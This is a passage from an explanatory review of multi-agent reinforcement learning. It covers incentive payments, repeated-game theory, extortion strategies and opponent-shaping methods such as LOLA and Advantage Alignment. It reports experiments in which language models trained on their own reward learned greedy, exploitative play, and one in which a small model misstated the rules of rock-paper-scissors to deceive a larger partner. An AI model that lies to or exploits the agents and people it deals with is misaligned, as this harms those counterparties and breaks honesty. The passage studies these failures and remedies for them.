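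In this design, nobody reports the losses, so the designer has to estimate them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest doing this through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but do not attempt it. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) proposes a shortcut in which the agent estimates the reward it would get in the other's place. A robot that collects cans could then work out that taking a can from another robot makes that robot lose a point, but it would learn nothing about how its actions affect a person trying to sleep.

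Even with good estimates, points may not mean the same thing to different agents, and the designer has to choose the weights. The designer could choose a negative weight, which would reward the agent for doing harm. The most realistic setting may be a household robot that works while the residents are out, an example Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention. The robot's owner decides whose losses count, knows roughly what they are, and can refuse to buy a robot that ignores them.

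### Paying other agents to cooperate

The last repair keeps each agent's own goal and lets the agents reward each other. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) had each agent learn both a policy and how much reward to give each of the others for what they do. The recipient adds this incentive to its ordinary reward and learns from the total. The giver then adjusts the incentives it offers, based on how earlier ones changed the recipient's policy, to raise its own return minus the reward it gives away.

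One test used a game called Escape Room, in which one player can earn 10 points by leaving through a door. The door opens only if another player pulls a lever, and that player loses 1 point for doing so. Ordinary learners never got the door open, because nobody had a reason to pull the lever. Two agents that could reward each other came close to the best possible total of 9 points. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total came close to that of agents trained centrally on the joint reward.

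Making payment one of the available actions wasn't enough. A payment takes effect only after the recipient has learned from it, usually several episodes later, but ordinary training credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. Agents trained this way sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely from run to run.

Each agent gives reward to others only to raise its own return, so it can also use these incentives to exploit them. In Yang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, two agents that could both give incentives learned to cooperate, but when one was paired with an ordinary learner, it induced its partner to cooperate and then defected. Recipients could not refuse an incentive, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing the method.

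In his master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) tried the obvious remedy. He counts an agent as exploited if it ends up with less, including payments, than it would have earned by learning independently. When he lowered the prize in Escape Room from 10 points to 1.1, independent learners stayed put and scored 0. When agents could pay each other, one learned to pull the lever, the other stopped paying, and the first kept pulling it at a loss.

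Chelărescu then let agents reject payments. The exploitation stopped, but the cooperation did too, and both agents ended at 0. He concludes that cooperation without exploitation is delicate.

The result is weaker evidence against a right to refuse than it might seem. The agent that pulls the lever loses 1 and the prize is 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves both agents better off. A learner could easily miss such a narrow range. The sender also lost the payment when the recipient rejected it, which made every offer risky. A larger prize and refundable offers might have given a different result.

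An agent that gives some of its reward to another can also lose. When Chelărescu ran the method in Cleanup, the agent that cleaned the river ended with about +100 and the agent that gave it reward ended with about −60, whereas independent learners earned about 5 each. A right to refuse such transfers would not have helped the agent that made them.

In the simulations, a payment is added directly to the reward that the recipient is trained to increase. A company can't change another company's training this way. It can pay the other company, but the money affects the agent only if the agent's reward includes it. The company would also want a contract to ensure that the work continues as long as the payments do. The agent at the lever kept working without pay, whereas a worker whose wages stop can strike or sue.

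## Repeated play: when self-interest restrains exploitation

Agents that expect to meet again can punish each other for exploitation, much as workers can strike against an employer who will need them next week. This is a serious objection to the four-step argument. If an agent exploits a partner today and loses that partner's cooperation tomorrow, its own return falls. Training on the task reward could then teach the agent restraint, without anyone adding a penalty for harm.

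The objection is correct for some games. In those games, the other agents' responses restrain exploitation, so it matters when they will respond that way and what else they might do.

### How patient an agent has to be

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma over and over. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Game theorists call this policy grim trigger.

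An agent that keeps cooperating with such a partner earns 3 in every round, for a return of 3/(1 − γ). If it defects, it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so the condition is

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At γ = 0.9, cooperating returns 30 and defecting returns 14. At γ = 0.3, cooperating returns about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so the threat of permanent retaliation isn't enough to deter defection.

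The discount factor can also represent doubt about whether there will be another round. An agent that values future rewards fully, but expects the game to continue with probability 0.5 after each round, makes the same calculation as one with γ = 0.5. If an agent with γ = 0.9 also expects the game to continue with probability 0.5, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is too low.

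If both agents know in advance which round is last, the threat disappears. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, confirm that defection in every round is then the only equilibrium, but add that people often seem to cooperate anyway when there are many rounds. One explanation is that each player thinks the other might be a type who rewards cooperation, and so finds it worth keeping up a good reputation.

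Language models don't all follow the backward reasoning either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers differed in how they cooperated when prompts announced 10 rounds with the same player.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger can support many patterns of play besides steady cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could produce together can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to.

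In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always get at least 1 per round by defecting, so the theorem covers every feasible pair of averages that are both above 1. The table gives four patterns, each of which is an equilibrium at γ = 0.9 if both agents respond to any departure from it by defecting forever.

| Pattern | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
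| They take turns defecting | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Agent 2 always cooperates, agent 1 every second round | 4 | 1.5 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |

The third pattern is exploitative, yet agent 2 does best by accepting it. In a round when agent 1 is due to defect, agent 2 can expect a return of about 14.2 by cooperating and 10 by rebelling. When agent 1 is due to cooperate, the figures are about 15.8 and 14.

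A threat supports an equilibrium more convincingly if the players would carry it out. They would carry out a threat of permanent defection, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of a single round. Harsher punishments may hurt the punisher too. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that the theorem still holds for two players when every threat has to be credible. For more players, they need an extra condition. In their two-player proof, both players punish a departure for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern.

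The folk theorem therefore supports the objection only in part, because restraint can be an equilibrium among selfish agents, but so can almost any other outcome. Both agents have the same task reward in all four rows of the table, so the reward doesn't determine which row they end up in. This is the omission in step 4 of the argument.

The shared-resource game gives a similar result. If both agents take 3 units, each earns 18 per round. An agent that breaks this arrangement does best by taking 4.5, which earns it 20.25 once. If both then go back to taking 4, each earns 16 in every later round, so restraint holds if γ is at least (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16), or about 0.53. But either agent could instead threaten to take 12 units and make the resource worthless. Because each can force the other down to 0 this way, the folk theorem also allows a patient pair to settle on a split of 35 to 1.

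The threat of retaliation also protects only those who can retaliate. If the two agents are firms, the threat that limits each to 3 units sustains a cartel at the expense of buyers, who cannot retaliate.

### Extortion

The exploitative pattern above requires both agents to expect the same unequal arrangement. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player alone can impose an unequal relation between the scores. A player using one of their strategies cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the previous round.

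The table gives a strategy that enforces an extortion factor of 3. "Surplus" means a player's payoff in the last round minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

| Last round | Extorter's chance of cooperating next | Change from last round | Extorter's surplus − 3 × victim's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
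| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In the first two rows the extorter has just cooperated, so its chance of cooperating falls from 1, and in the other two rows it starts from 0. Over a long game these changes have to average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so the last column averages zero as well. Whatever the victim does, the long-run average scores therefore satisfy

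s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1),

where s_X is the extorter's score per round and s_Y is the victim's.

The victim can raise its own score only by raising the extorter's surplus three times as much. Its best response is to cooperate in every round. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, on average, and defects in the other 4:

- The extorter averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73.
- The victim averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11, or about 1.91.

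The victim scores lower by fighting back than by giving in. If it always defects, both players end up with 1. The same happens if it plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, because tit-for-tat equalises the two long-run scores and the only equal scores that satisfy the equation are 1 and 1. Remembering more of the game doesn't help, since Press and Dyson prove that against an opponent with a one-round memory, any longer-memory policy scores exactly as well as some one-round policy.

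Extortion is limited because the victim needs some reason to cooperate. As the extortion factor grows, the extorter's best possible score approaches 4.33 and the victim's falls towards 1, the score it could get by defecting. With a factor of 3, the two scores add up to about 5.64, close to the 6 points of full cooperation, so a designer who checked only total welfare would hardly notice the extortion.

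Nobody can make such a demand in a single round, so here repetition makes the exploitation possible. The most vulnerable victim is one that keeps adjusting its policy to raise its own score, as naive multi-agent training does. Press and Dyson simulated this kind of learner against an extorter with a fixed strategy and an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they plot, small improvements led the learner to the outcome that was best for the extorter, in which the extorter scored about 3.94 points and the learner 1.59. They have no proof that this always happens, but a much larger set of runs had the same result.

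A victim that knows the extorter may change its strategy can also refuse to cooperate until the extorter asks for less, though refusing lowers both players' payoffs. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. They add that refusing is pointless if the extorter's strategy is fixed.

The same logic can work against an extorter that learns. Against a partner that sticks to tit-for-tat, any extortion factor above 1 leaves the extorter with 1 point, while a fair strategy could earn it 3. *Outlearning extortioners* argues similarly that what it calls unbending strategies can foster fairness. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortion is harder to discipline when the extorter gains something extra from being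 ahead. A designer who adds a prize for beating rivals may therefore accidentally protect extortion.

People sometimes give in to extortionate programs. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games between people and computer players. When the games were long enough and people knew their opponent was a computer, extortionate strategies earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. People may have seen little point in holding out against a machine, but the result alone doesn't establish their reasons.

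### What restraint depends on

The threat of retaliation restrains an agent only if its partner knows who did the harm, remembers it, encounters the agent again and can hurt it. AI agents in open markets meet these conditions to very different degrees.

Recognition is often the weakest point. Suppose the victim can trace each defection with probability q, and otherwise carries on cooperating. Grim trigger then works only if

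γ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

With q = 1, this is the earlier threshold of 0.5. If the victim can trace only one defection in ten, γ has to be at least 0.91. In groups, victims also need to tell the possible culprits apart. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves a version of the theorem for players who see only the results of each other's actions. Its central condition is that there is some pattern of play in which no two players' departures would produce the same distribution of results. When crawlers pose as ordinary browsers, it is very hard for the host to tell them apart, because it sees only that its servers are slow. Culprits are much easier to identify in a marketplace that ties every program to a verified account.

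A computer can easily store whether each partner has ever cheated, which is all the memory grim trigger needs. But a language model that starts every conversation afresh has no record of earlier dealings unless its software supplies one. The record is also of little use if a cheater can open a new account.

A factory and its regular supplier have a long horizon of future deals, but a buying program and a stranded traveller have almost none. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that cooperation becomes feasible when the players can't anticipate how often they will play. For a trained agent, the horizon during training matters too. If each training episode contains a single deal, the return never includes what the agent loses when a partner leaves, even if the agent later deals with the same firms for years.

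Retaliation deters less when the betrayed partner has less power to lower the defector's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner can cut that payoff from 3 to 1. If the defector had other customers and would still earn 2.5, the patience threshold for cooperation would rise to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If it would still earn 3, no amount of patience would make it cooperate. Retaliation is also weaker in large groups. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* points out that in a large group whose members make mistakes, an individual has very limited control over the others.

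Programs that trade regularly on a platform with verified accounts could plausibly meet all four conditions. Anonymous crawlers don't meet the recognition condition, and one-off deals with strangers don't meet the horizon condition. Laboratory games are designed to meet most of the conditions, so their encouraging results are hard to apply elsewhere. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. They tended to be nice (avoiding defecting first), provocable (retaliating when provoked) and generous (forgiving some defections). They also responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. But they always had an identifiable opponent and multiple rounds in which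 to respond.

### Social skill and the will to spare others

One might hope that an agent able to handle all this would learn to treat others well. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including social intelligence. They argue that an agent whose environment contains people or animals can usually earn more reward if it can anticipate and influence them, so training on reward will produce that ability. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might learn to encourage young children to make less mess.

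The hypothesis concerns social ability, which can also serve exploitation. Silver and colleagues' examples include bluffing, hiding information and a squirrel that misleads others about where its nuts are. They count the ability to profit from other agents' mistakes as an advantage of reward maximisation, since an equilibrium strategy would assume that others make none. Extortion also takes social skill. An agent that Piche and colleagues trained on its own reward showed such skill when it misstated the rules of rock-paper-scissors to claim the more valuable role and got a fixed GPT-5 nano to accept.

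Silver and colleagues also point out that reward maximisation has a unique optimal value, while a general-sum game can have many equilibrium values. The optimal value is unique once the other agents' behaviour is given. At γ = 0.9, the best return in the prisoner's dilemma is 30 against grim trigger and 10 against a partner that always defects, but the reward doesn't determine which partner the agent will face. If the partner is also learning, its future policy depends partly on how the agent treats it.

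Others reject the hypothesis itself. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation can't explain social intelligence, among other abilities. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to relying on a single number. Even if Silver and colleagues are right, an agent that spares its partners only because they can retaliate has a reason to stop when they no longer can. Tests that shorten the horizon or weaken the partner could help reveal such an agent, since an agent firmly disposed to spare others should change its behaviour much less.

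### Specifying the equilibrium

If the reward doesn't choose among equilibria, a designer can state the choice separately. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, do this for agents that each have a written goal, such as reaching a place while avoiding collisions. An agent's score is its probability of achieving its goal, and welfare is the average score. Their algorithm looks for a high-welfare equilibrium in two stages:

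1. It picks groups of agents and trains joint policies as if each group were a single agent trying to achieve all its members' goals. It ranks the resulting policies by welfare.
2. Starting from the top, it checks whether any agent could gain by departing from the policy while all the others do their best to punish it. If no agent could gain more than a small margin, ε, the algorithm adds the punishments to the policy and returns it. Otherwise it tries the next one.

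The check models a zero-sum game between each possible deviator and a coalition of all the other agents. If a deviator would still do better under the coalition's harshest punishment than by complying, no threat can sustain the arrangement.

In one example, four cars approach a crossing. The black car's goal is to cross before the green and orange cars, and their goal is to cross before the black car. The blue car's goal is to cross before the black car and stay a car's length ahead of the green and orange cars. If the black car waited, the other three could succeed. But the blue car's goal leaves a gap behind it, and the others can't stop the black car from entering it. The algorithm therefore rejects the plan in which the black car waits and selects one in which only the black and blue cars succeed.

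Its welfare in this example averaged 0.49 over ten runs. A method that picked the best equilibrium one step at a time reached 0.45. When the cars learned in parallel from their own rewards, welfare was 0.11, and the result was not an equilibrium, because switching policy would have raised some car's chance of success by 0.22 on average.

The algorithm doesn't always find the best equilibrium. In a variant, the blue car no longer had to keep its distance. It could have waited in the middle of the crossing until the green and orange cars caught up, and all three would have succeeded. That policy wasn't among the candidates, so the algorithm again chose a plan in which only two cars succeed.

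Average welfare can also be high while some agents fail completely, as the green and orange cars did, so a designer who cares about fairness would have to specify it too. The method also needs one planner who can train all the cars together and set how each one punishes the others, and firms that train their agents separately have no such planner.

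## Why agents that learn from their own reward end up defecting

When firms train their agents separately, each agent changes its policy to raise its own return, and nobody chooses which equilibrium the group reaches. In the prisoner's dilemma, these changes usually lead to mutual defection, even when the agents are patient enough to sustain cooperation.

### The slope in a single round

Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. With the payoffs used so far (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one defects), agent 1's expected payoff is

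J₁ = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

A policy-gradient method moves p in whichever direction raises J₁ while q stays fixed. The slope is

∂J₁/∂p = −(1 + q).

The slope lies between −1 and −2 for every q, so each update makes agent 1 less cooperative. It is steepest when the partner always cooperates. A neural network adjusts its parameters rather than p itself, but this changes the size of the steps, not their direction.

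The summed payoff is 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq. Its slope in p is 3 − 2q, which lies between 1 and 3, so an agent trained on the sum learns to cooperate. This slope exceeds the slope of agent 1's own payoff by 4 − q, which is agent 2's gain from agent 1's cooperation. Agent 1's task reward leaves out this gain.

Suppose both agents start at 0.9 and each moves by a tenth of its slope. Both drop to 0.71. If only agent 1 had changed, its payoff would have risen from 2.89 to 3.25, but because both changed, it falls to 2.63. After another step, both are at about 0.54 and earn 2.33. At each step, each agent makes a change that would raise its own payoff if its partner stayed the same, but the two changes together leave both agents worse off.

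### Why repetition does not rescue naive training

Retaliation can make cooperation an equilibrium among patient agents, but training may not reach that equilibrium. An agent learns to cooperate only if its partner already responds to its actions.

Suppose agent 2 is more likely to cooperate after agent 1 has cooperated than after it has defected, and call the difference in probability R. Tit-for-tat has an R of 1, and a partner that ignores agent 1's moves has an R of 0. If agent 1 cooperates once instead of defecting, it loses 1 + q immediately. It also raises agent 2's chance of cooperating in the next round by R, and agent 2's cooperation is worth 4 − p to agent 1. With a discount factor γ, the slope becomes

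−(1 + q) + γR(4 − p).

At p = q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this equals −1.5 + 3.15R. Agent 1 therefore learns to cooperate only if R is above about 0.48. An untrained network's moves hardly depend on its partner's last move, so R is close to 0 and the agents learn to defect, much as they would in a single-round game.

Agent 2 doesn't learn to respond to agent 1's moves because naive multi-agent training treats agent 1's policy as fixed. If agent 1 cooperates half the time whatever agent 2 does, agent 2 earns the same average reward from tit-for-tat as from tossing a coin. Responding would increase agent 2's reward only by changing what agent 1 learns, and the training ignores that effect. The update therefore doesn't favour a higher R, while both agents keep learning to defect more. Once both always defect, an agent that cooperates alone loses a point a round, so neither has a reason to change.

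### Early experiments

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained several kinds of Q-learner on the repeated game. All learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had more trouble against other Q-learners, whose behaviour kept changing. Those that remembered more rounds and spent longer trying out different moves did best. Later papers often cite this study for the claim that Q-learners end up defecting permanently, which is a stronger claim than Sandholm and Crites make in their abstract.

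Naive learners don't always settle into permanent defection. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) mentions a 2023 result that Q-learners training against themselves can find a cooperative strategy called Pavlov if they start with very optimistic estimates of their returns. Pavlov repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one.

In these games, an agent cooperates or defects in a single move. Outside the laboratory, cooperation is usually a matter of degree and takes time to show. One fishing trip, for example, isn't enough to tell whether a fleet is overfishing. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a sequential social dilemma, a Markov game in which cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies. To test whether a game qualifies, researchers choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam. They call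 policies below one threshold cooperative and policies above a higher threshold defecting. They then play the two kinds against each other and check whether the returns meet the conditions for a one-round social dilemma.

Their apple-gathering game passed this test, and so did a game called Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf catches it, both receive a reward if the other is close enough. The wolves were also naive learners, but they hunted together more often when the shared reward was larger or could be shared from further away. In the apple game, when further training changed how often the agents fired, they almost always fired more. How much naive learners cooperate therefore depends heavily on the game's payoffs.

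### Language models trained on their own rewards

These learners started with no knowledge of social life. Language models have read a great deal about fairness and trust, and developers train them further to behave well. Piche and colleagues tested whether this protects them. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on three repeated games for two players:

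- In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt never named the game and called the moves A and B, so that the models couldn't rely on having read about it.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to a player, and both players can see all the values.
- In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins, and the hands and requests become public before the next round.

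In both splitting games, the players submit their requests at the same time, and the rules scale the requests down in proportion if they add up to too much. A player that asks for x of the ten coins while the other asks for y receives

10x / max(10, x + y).

This rises with x whatever y is, so a player earns the most in any single round by asking for all the coins. If both players do so, each gets five coins, worth 50 points with a winning hand and 5 with a losing one, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100 points, and over many rounds each averages 50. A player with a losing hand gains only 5 points by asking for everything, while its partner loses 50.

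Naive training ended in greedy play in all three games and for all three model families. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the score for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models scored better than greedy play for a while and then fell back. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play, so training didn't destroy any high-scoring cooperation there. The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

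Heavy discounting of future rewards doesn't explain the defection. Piche and colleagues used discount factors of 0.9 and 0.96, well above the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when both players would answer a defection by defecting forever. Their games lasted ten rounds, but they found no difference when they trained agents on games of random length instead.

Other agents were trained on the sum of both players' rewards. In Trust-and-Split, two of these cooperators earned 49.9 points each per round, close to the maximum. When cooperators met greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6. Exploiting a cooperator therefore earned the greedy agent 0.7 points more than a cooperator earns with another cooperator, while its partner earned 32.4 less. The cooperators had trained only with each other, and the summed reward gave them little reason to retaliate,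 since taking coins from a partner that values them more lowers the total.

Training against a fixed partner also produced exploitation. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 17 times larger. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap in rewards then widened. Sometimes it did so by misstating the rules. For example, when it had scissors and GPT-OSS had rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS should therefore ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS used its reasoning for arithmetic, did not consider that its partner might be lying, and went along with the claim. Another agent, trained against GPT-5 nano, also misstated the rules, but it needed about 150 steps to start exploiting its partner, and that experiment was a single run. Both target models date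 from 2025 and ran at low reasoning effort, so newer models, or the same ones with more time to think, might catch the lie.

### Adding the partner's learning to the update

An agent that expected its partner to learn would have a reason to reward good behaviour and punish bad. Opponent shaping is training that takes the partner's learning into account. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach with a method called LOLA.

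A naive agent improves J₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return given both agents' current parameters. A LOLA agent instead improves J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after its partner has taken one naive learning step. That step is Δθ₂ = η ∂J₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the partner's steps. Agent 1 then changes its parameters in the direction

∂J₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂J₁/∂θ₂)(∂²J₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The term before the plus sign is the naive update, and the term after it is the shaping term, which is a product of two factors. The second derivative measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's update, and ∂J₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 would gain as a result.

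In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term gives agent 1 a reason to respond to its partner. Suppose agent 2 cooperates half the time whatever happens, and agent 1 can raise its responsiveness, R, while still cooperating half the time on average. The naive update gives agent 1 no reason to raise R. But agent 2's slope is −1.5 + 3.15R, so a higher R makes agent 2 slower to learn to defect and, if R is high enough, makes it learn to cooperate instead. Agent 2's cooperation is worth 3.5 points a round to agent 1, so the shaping term favours a higher R.

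The shaping term has the opposite effect in a single round. Agent 1 has no earlier move to respond to, so it can change only p. Agent 2's slope is then −(1 + p), which means agent 2 learns to defect more slowly if agent 1 defects more. The shaping term therefore makes agent 1 even less cooperative.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. The table gives average payoffs per round, weighted by the discount factor.

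| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and came close to full cooperation. A naive learner also did better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, though the LOLA agent got the larger share of the improvement. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate learner, which assumed that its partner was using LOLA. This learner and its partner both did slightly worse than two ordinary LOLA agents.

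LOLA has practical problems, however. It needs the partner's parameters or an estimate of them, and estimating them made cooperation less reliable in a coin-collecting game. The computation for the shaping term grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules out using LOLA for large language models. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner. According to *COLA* (2022), this leads to "arrogant" behaviour, because each LOLA agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) also traces LOLA's failures to agents that press ahead and expect the partner to give way.

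### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues found a way to shape a partner that takes much less computation. They assume that the higher the return the partner expects from a move, the more likely it is to choose that move. Agent 1 can't choose agent 2's moves, but it can affect the return agent 2 gets from them. If agent 1 raises agent 2's return after being treated well and lowers it after being treated badly, agent 2 will come to prefer the moves that suit agent 1.

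The method, Advantage Alignment, changes the credit that agent 1's training gives to each move. An agent's advantage in a round, A, is how much better the outcome was for it than its average in that situation. In round t, the credit is

A₁(t) + βγ · [Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t).

- A₁(t) is agent 1's own advantage in this round. Naive training uses only this.
- The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most.
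- A₂(t) is agent 2's advantage in this round.
- β sets the strength of the shaping term. At β = 0, the method is naive training.

Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperate half the time after every outcome, so each averages a reward of 2.25 per round. If agent 1 cooperates now, its expected reward is 1.5, an advantage of −0.75, and agent 2's is 4, an advantage of +1.75. The table shows the credit for cooperating at β = 1 and γ = 0.9, counting only the last round in the sum.

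| Last round | Agent 1's advantage then | Shaping term | Total credit for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.75 | +1.06 | +0.31 |
| Only agent 1 defected | +2.75 | +3.90 | +3.15 |
| Only agent 2 defected | −2.25 | −3.19 | −3.94 |
| Both defected | −1.25 | −1.77 | −2.52 |

Naive training would give cooperation a credit of −0.75 in every row. With the shaping term, training favours cooperation after agent 2 cooperates and defection after it defects, which is tit-for-tat. The small networks that Duque and colleagues trained on this game learned a policy much like it.

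In this example, setting the term's strength, β, below about 0.7 would leave the first row negative. But Piche and colleagues found that if β is too large, the shaping term can outweigh the agent's own reward. An agent can then raise its credit by doing badly itself, because its poor record and its partner's loss are both negative, and multiplying them gives a positive number. They chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greedy play.

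The method also requires every agent's advantages during training, so somebody has to see all the rewards, which competing firms might not share. The agent doesn't need this information after training.

### Cooperation that survives greedy partners

To use Advantage Alignment with language models, Piche and colleagues compared games that started from the same random draws, so that luck didn't count as good play. They also had the model play some training games against older versions of itself. The model failed to improve in Trust-and-Split without the common draws, and it became greedy in Split No-Comm without the older versions. When they kept both but removed the shaping term, the model played greedily in all three games.

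The table compares greedy and Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split. In each cell, the first number is the agent's own reward per round and the second is its partner's.

| Partner | Greedy agent | Advantage Alignment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Another of the same kind | 27.5, 27.5 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Greedy agent | 27.5, 27.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator trained on summed rewards | 50.6, 17.5 | 44.9, 37.1 |

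An Advantage Alignment agent loses a little to a greedy partner before it retaliates, but far less than the cooperator does. In one game it also forgave its partner, asking for more after the partner had been greedy, then sharing again once the partner did. When Piche and colleagues froze such an agent and trained a new one against it on task reward alone, the new agent learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most reward. They also tried telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, which worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the splitting games.

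Training was unreliable, though. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended at the score of permanently greedy agents, which implies that the other six averaged about 46 when playing themselves. Those two runs eventually had faulty updates, and their models increasingly failed to follow the required answer format. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. They hadn't tuned the settings for that model, so better settings might work.

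All the language-model experiments involved two players. With small networks, Duque and colleagues trained seven agents to share apple bushes that die if the agents pick them bare. In tests with five copies of the trained agent and two exploiters, their best agent scored 1.63 and the best of the other methods scored 0.94, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a trained exploiter. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the update for any number of agents, with a shaping term that includes the advantages of all the other agents. But retaliation is harder to target in a group, since an agent that leaves fewer apples for a defector also leaves fewer for everyone else.

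### Does shaping remove exploitation or improve it?

Advantage Alignment agents also exploited partners that never retaliate. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 against cooperators that earned 37.1. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 against unconditional cooperators that earned 102.7. The cooperators did much worse against purely greedy players, earning 17.5 and 68.3 in the two games. Shaping reduced the exploitation of such partners in these experiments, but an agent that valued its partner's points as much as its own would have had no reason for the exploitation that remained.

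This is because shaping makes an agent account for how its partner will respond and learn, which fixes the omission in step 4 of the argument. It doesn't fix the omission in step 3, since the agent still isn't penalised for its partner's losses. A LOLA or Advantage Alignment agent helps its partner because doing so encourages the partner to behave in ways that benefit the agent. If the agent could gain more by teaching its partner to accept bad treatment, it would have the same reason to do that.

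*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) presents ShapeLLM, a method that works without access to the partner's parameters or rewards. A naive learner and a shaper, both built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, play five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updates its policy after every episode. The shaper updates only after all five, to raise its total reward over the series, and its prompt contains a running count of past outcomes throughout. It can therefore learn how its behaviour in one episode affects what its partner does in later ones.

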